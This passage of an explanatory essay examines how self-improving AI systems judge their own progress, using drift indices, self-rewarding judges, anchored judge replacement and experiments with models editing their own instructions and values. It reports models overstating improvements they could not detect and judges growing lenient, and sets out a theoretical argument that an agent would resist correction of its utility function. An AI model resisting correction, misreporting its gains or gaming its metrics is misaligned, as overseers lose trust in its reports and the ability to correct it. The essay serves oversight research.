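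The main safeguard is a *Goal Drift Index*, a weighted sum of four differences between the latest answer and the first one. These are differences in meaning (weighted 0.38), the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), format (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The loop stops if the index exceeds a threshold, set at 0.44 in the experiment. It also stops if an answer violates every constraint, if quality seems likely to fall back, or if quality hardly changes for three cycles.

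| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications. Gains in the first few cycles came with less drift than later gains, so Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles. They also recommend saving a checkpoint at every cycle so that people can return to an earlier version.

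Sahoo and colleagues never ran the same loop without the safeguards, so their experiment doesn't show that the safeguards caused the good results. They only state that drift would probably have been higher without them. The quality scores also relied on reference answers, which a live system doesn't have for new tasks.

Measuring drift from the first answer can detect slow changes that a comparison with the previous cycle would miss. But it counts a corrected mistake as drift, and it can't reveal a problem that was there from the start, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. In the ten-task example, the agent's answers to the tasks it still solved would look the same after every update, so the index might barely change as the number of failures grew, unless the sample included the failed tasks.

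The reporting is inconsistent too. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, and the number of calibration tasks as both six and 18. Its total of 3,780 cycles would mean that every task ran for all 20 cycles, but it also says that most converged after about eight.

The support company could still use a drift index to flag updates for staff to read closely, but it shouldn't treat a low reading as a reason to accept an update. To test the index, the company could apply it to past updates that staff have already judged, including some harmful ones, and count how many it would have flagged.

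## When the system sets or changes its own standard

The support company's agent can report a problem with its objective statement but can't edit it. Many self-improving systems have more control over their standards. Some train the judge that scores them, and in a recent experiment, models had to decide what counted as an improvement.

| What the system controls | What this would mean for the support agent | What people still control |
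|---|---|---|
| Its judge | It learns to score replies, and its scores train the next version | The instructions for scoring |
| Its rubric | It adds a criterion, such as giving the refund date | The aim behind the rubric |
| Its next problem | It practises on billing disputes instead of password resets | How to score a solution |
| What "better" means | It decides that short conversations matter more than correct ones | Whether to use the result |

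Mistakes are easiest to find in a judge, because people can compare its scores with experts' verdicts. When the system has changed the aim, people have to agree on the aim before they can call anything a mistake, so these mistakes are the hardest to find.

Letting a system choose its next problem works well where an exact check exists. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, a language model sets itself programming problems and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The reward for setting a problem is one minus the model's success rate, or zero if it never succeeds. A problem the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it always solves earns nothing. This keeps the problems difficult but solvable, though not necessarily useful to anyone.

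### A model that trains its own judge

The best-known early method comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues:

1. People supply a small set of instructions with good answers, and examples of how to score an answer out of five.
2. The model writes new instructions and several answers to each.
3. The same model scores the answers.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to write answers like the lowest.
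5. The updated model repeats the process, so the next round has a new judge as well as a new writer.

Over two such rounds, the share of the model's answers that an outside AI judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from about 10% to 20%. The model's own judgements also agreed slightly more often with human rankings. But its answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the rise probably overstates how much the answers improved.

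The method is risky because the writer and the judge have the same weights, and therefore the same errors. Suppose the support agent has learned that refunds take three days, when they take ten. It will write "three days" in most replies, approve those replies when it scores them, and mark down the few that give the right answer. Training then makes the right answer even rarer. Scoring each reply several times doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. Zhou's maths experiment ended this way, with the model accepting nearly all its answers, right or wrong.

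Training also changes the judge, so a rising average score may only mean that the judge has become more lenient.

### Replacing the judge during the search

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps the idea of an improving judge but tests each new judge against something outside the loop. Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods:

1. One judge stays fixed for the whole period and scores every candidate agent.
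2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival judges and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known verdicts. For judges of scientific papers, the anchor consists of past decisions to accept or reject. For judges of Olympiad proofs, it consists of human grades.
3. At the end of the period, a rival takes over only if it does better on the anchor. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, so that a short lucky streak isn't enough. With a 5th-percentile estimate, a rival that was right 9 times out of 10 gets about 0.64, while a current judge that was right 80 times out of 100 gets about 0.73 and stays.
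4. If the judge changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the rest, such as test results, and has the new judge score old candidates only when the search returns to them.

Erasing the scores lets a new judge influence the ranking of candidates. In a control run that kept the scores, replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking.

Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a replacement judge can be. If every measured anchor score is within η of the true one, the new judge's true score is at most 2η below the old judge's. With an error of up to 2 points, one replacement can lower the score by at most 4 points, but ten could lower it by 40 if each used fresh measurements. Comparing all the judges on the same stored measurements prevents these losses from adding up, but an anchor becomes less reliable with repeated use, like any held-out set.

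On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the system's best coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. The judge that evolved alongside the coder was a code reviewer, and it supplemented the benchmark's tests.

Paper writing is a better test of the idea, because no benchmark scores a new paper directly. At similar search cost, four AI reviewers accepted these shares of each writer's papers:

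| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-judge search | Writer from Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reviewer built by people | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from the Hyperagents work | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-judge search | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

The last reviewer comes from the same system as the second writer, but the result holds without it, with averages of 26% and 42%. The bigger problem is that the reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 2% to 81%. No human reviewed the papers, so the experiment shows only that the writer became better at satisfying AI reviewers. In proof writing, the system's best prover had the highest average score, but it lost that lead when Iacob and colleagues left out their own grader. It then averaged 4.03 points out of 7, compared with 4.08 for a system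 built by people.

The reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this bias in their own system, Iacob and colleagues kept the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29–31% of the AI-written ones. Half of the human papers had actually been accepted, so the reviewer was too strict overall. Equal acceptance rates are also the right target only if the human and AI-written papers are equally good, and nobody checked whether they were.

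In this design, people choose the anchor and the scoring rules, so the system changes its judge without changing the aim.

### Models that define improvement themselves

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models almost complete freedom over the aim. Each model started with empty instructions and could draft new ones, test them in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt them or declare that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned goal, in some it was asked to make itself happier, and in some it was asked for a better version of itself and could decide what "better" meant. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

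The models differed mainly in whether they stopped. Two Claude models stopped in all nine of their runs, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine, and when Stroganov let one of its runs continue past the usual limit of 20 versions, the model was still making changes at version 101. Across all models, the model stopped in 15 of the 18 runs with no assigned goal, compared with 7 of the 18 in which it was asked for improvement.

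Stroganov then audited a sample of changes from the improvement runs. For each one, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old instructions and under the new ones. The same model, using the old instructions, then judged which answer was better, without knowing which instructions had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

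| Model | Comparisons | New version better | Old version better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not detect any difference made by its own changes. Yet at version 50, it claimed a significant improvement after replacing words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" in the same eight sections. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called it a genuine step forward. GPT-5.1's instructions grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the older version's shorter answers. The 8–3 result for GPT-5.1 could be luck, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

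The Claude models did better mostly because of their first set of instructions. Of their six later changes, two improved performance, two worsened it and two made no distinguishable difference. Even the first set was unreliable. Across all five models, it beat having no instructions in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

The models wrote 631 notes explaining their decisions but never mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. GPT-4o also ran 531 test conversations in the improvement runs but never compared two versions on the same question, which a fixed test suite would have forced it to do.

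Each model judged its own answers, so the audit shows whether the model could see a difference, not whether the answers were better by any outside measure. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Stopping early isn't always good judgement, since a model that stops after one version may miss improvements that more testing would have found. The models' stated values stayed fairly stable, with honesty, clarity and curiosity appearing in most runs of every model, but Stroganov measured only the text of the instructions, not the models' behaviour.

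### Giving an agent values, then letting it edit them

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, kept the scoring fixed and varied the advice given to the agents. The agents, which used Claude Opus 5, repeatedly improved programs for six tasks, such as packing circles into a square. Their instructions included a short statement of values based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what people care about. The four statements covered openness to change, conservation (keeping to what is proven), self-enhancement and self-transcendence. One control group received no statement of values, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. Each group did ten runs of 15 sessions per task, and a separate program scored the results on hidden cases.

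Openness did best overall and conservation worst. A randomly chosen openness run would score higher than a randomly chosen conservation run about 79% of the time. In a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness run beat every conservation run. All the openness runs on that problem ended with a flexible search over individual cells, while all the conservation runs kept a simpler method based on columns.

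The values had more effect where the agent had more freedom. In the game 2048, the gap between the best and worst groups was 1.81 standard deviations when agents could rewrite the whole program, and 0.70 when they could only adjust a fixed engine.

These "values" are close to working advice, since the openness statement tells the agent to prefer a bold change to a safe one. The statement scored lower when it was rewritten as strict rules, and it lost its advantage over conservation with Haiku, a cheaper model. On the two tasks that Liang and colleagues examined closely, openness tended to produce code that was harder to maintain. The score didn't include maintainability, so a company choosing values by score alone would have missed this problem.

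In a further experiment on the polygon problem, the agents could edit their values in every session:

| Starting values | Score with fixed values | Score with editable values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Editing made the good value statements worse and the bad ones better, and the average score across all four barely changed, from about 547,000 to 546,000. The edited statements were longer and more specific to the task. Values that an AI research agent had distilled from scientific papers did no better than having no stated values.

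Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to design the values, but this is only partly supported. After running the experiment, they knew that openness was the best choice, but a company that didn't know whether its values were good or bad might reasonably allow edits as insurance.

### When a rational agent would keep its aim

Liang and colleagues' agents could edit their values but not the score. If an agent could rewrite its *utility function*, the rule that assigns a value to every outcome, would it want to? Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They distinguish three kinds of agent:

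- A *hedonistic* agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but ignores how a rewrite would change its later behaviour.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how it would behave after a rewrite.

If uₜ is the utility function at time t, γ the discount factor and hₜ₊ₖ the history up to k steps later, the values of a plan are

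- hedonistic: Σ γᵏ uₜ₊ₖ(hₜ₊ₖ)
- realistic: Σ γᵏ uₜ(hₜ₊ₖ)

Suppose the support agent gets a utility of 1 for each solved ticket and solves 1,600 a week. It could rewrite its utility function so that it gets 2,000 a week for doing nothing. A hedonistic agent compares 2,000 with 1,600 and makes the change. A realistic agent predicts that it would stop solving tickets, values that future at zero, and leaves its function unchanged. An ignorant agent expects to keep solving tickets either way, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident.

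A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, but only in ways that score at least as well under its current utility function. This guarantee assumes perfect planning. In 2020, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak showed that it fails for agents with limited rationality, whose performance can deteriorate rapidly when they modify themselves.

The guarantee also doesn't help if the utility function is wrong. A realistic agent would expect the company's correction to make it do worse by its current function, so it would have a reason to resist. The company wants an agent that doesn't change its own standard but lets people change it, and the theorem guarantees only the first.

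Today's language-model agents don't maximise an explicit utility function, but an improvement loop makes the hedonistic agent's mistake whenever it adopts a new judge because the system scores higher under that judge. The Red Queen design avoids this by comparing judges on the anchor.

### Judging a research direction

A system that does research also has to choose what to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines *research taste* as the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. AI companies still leave much of this to people. OpenAI said in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that it had reached an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic reported the same month that the share of research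 and development work that Claude leads had risen from under 1% in February to the 26% mentioned earlier, with people supervising.

Both companies measured this themselves. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings, which raises the problem of a system judging its own progress.

*TasteVal* (October 2026) compares models with human experts on one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them when given a fixed problem. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks that the models had not seen in training. It separates the researcher's role from the coder's so that programming skill doesn't distort the result. Twenty-four human researchers worked under the same budgets as the models.

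The results for 20 models show rapid progress. *TasteVal* expresses research taste as a compute multiplier, roughly how much computing power good choices are worth. This multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. With 40 hours on a graphics processor, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline at about one-thirtieth of the cost. However, the faster trend covers less than a year, and most of the progress came from shallow or moderate optimisation rather than new ideas. The tasks were also easy to check, and *TasteVal* does not measure how well a model selects problems.

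Models do worse when they have to compare possible directions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement between researchers was 77%. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, so it may have been little better than guessing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at sorting management research pitches into four levels of quality. Models they trained on journals' publication decisions did better, though that training could also teach a model a journal's prejudices.

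Another approach compares a model's ideas with what scientists went on to do. Zhong and colleagues gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models reached about 18% of the human level at matching the papers' ideas. They could identify the tasks and methods a field was working on but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. This is a good test of whether a model's ideas resemble those of its field, but it gives no credit for a better idea that nobody pursued. The University of Chicago's *PreScience*, another forecasting benchmark, distinguishes where science is heading from where it should be heading. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) likewise separates predicting an outcome from choosing the next step in a particular project.

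Researchers also differ in taste. *TIGER* (2026) trained judges on the preferences of two PhD researchers and three AI models. A judge trained on the second researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's preferences 80% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained on the first researcher's ratings and 46% for one trained on an AI model's ratings. If a research group's agenda followed an AI model's preferences, the group could end up with work that none of its members would have chosen.

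### Noticing that a question no longer matters

All these benchmarks give the model a problem, a pair of proposals or a field to work in, and none tests whether the model would notice that the question is no longer worth asking. Chen, Wang and Qu call the failure to notice this "frame lock-in".

Suppose 300 of the support company's 2,000 weekly tickets are about double charges. The agent solves 95% of these and 80% of the rest, so its overall resolution rate is about 82%. Then an engineer fixes the billing software so that it no longer charges customers twice. Customers are better off, but the agent's resolution rate falls to 80% because its easiest tickets have disappeared. A loop that could choose between repairing the software and improving its replies would therefore get a higher resolution rate by leaving the software broken.

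Judging the replies more accurately would not have revealed this problem. The company needs a second measure that doesn't improve just because there are more tickets, such as problems per customer, and a regular meeting where someone asks which tickets shouldn't exist. The agent can help by reporting common causes of tickets, and it should not lose points for suggesting work that would make part of its job unnecessary.

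### Fixed standards and outside anchors

Iacob and colleagues give several reasons for letting a standard change. A fixed benchmark stops being informative once most candidates pass it, and a system has time to learn to game it. Some work, such as writing a paper, has no benchmark at all. They also expect fixed human labels to limit how good a judge can become, so they added the papers that earlier judges had wrongly accepted.

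An outside anchor is useful because without one, nobody can tell whether the system has improved or the standard has become easier. Stroganov's experiment had no anchor, and models kept adopting changes that made no difference. The anchor has faults too, since past decisions can contain prejudice and old cases become unrepresentative. But people can find and correct those faults if the system can't alter the anchor or see its answers.

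The two positions are compatible, because a system can change its judge often if people control the anchor and rarely change it. The remaining disagreement is about work so advanced that people can no longer label it reliably. Anchoring is then only as good as the labels, and letting the system set its own standard doesn't make up for the missing knowledge.

### How to revise a standard

Anyone at the support company, including the agent, should be able to propose a change to the standard. A proposal should come with conversations where the current standard led to the wrong verdict. If the agent makes the proposal, staff should also look at a random sample of conversations, because the agent could pick only the cases that favour it.

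Who approves a change to the standard should depend on how much it affects. A new judge that applies the same rubric can replace the old one automatically if it does better on conversations staff have already graded. A new criterion needs approval from the people responsible for the rubric. A change to the aim or the limits must go through the full procedure in the objective statement. The people who approve a change shouldn't know which version of the agent would benefit from it or have to decide on an update at the same time.

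To separate a change in the agent from a change in the standard, the company has to score both versions under both rubrics. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80 | 88 |
| New version | 78 | 86 |

The new version is two points worse under either rubric, but a chart of each week's official score would show a rise from 80 to 86, entirely because the standard became easier. If the rubrics had ranked the versions differently, staff would have to read the conversations that caused the difference and decide which rubric was right.

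Rescoring requires saved conversations and working copies of old versions. The number of evaluations stays manageable if revisions become less frequent. Under Iacob and colleagues' formula, if the interval between revisions doubles each time, rescoring takes at most twice as many evaluations in total as the search itself.

The anchor also needs revising. The company could keep 200 graded conversations and replace 50 of them every quarter, testing the current judge on both the outgoing and incoming cases. Suppose the judge's grades match the staff's on 85% of the outgoing cases but only 70% of the incoming ones. Customers may have new kinds of problem, or the company may have chosen judges that happened to suit the outgoing cases. To find out which, staff can grade some recent conversations about familiar problems. If the judge does well on those, the company should add criteria for the new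 problems. If it does badly, the 85% overstated its accuracy, and the company should recheck any update it accepted based on that judge's scores.
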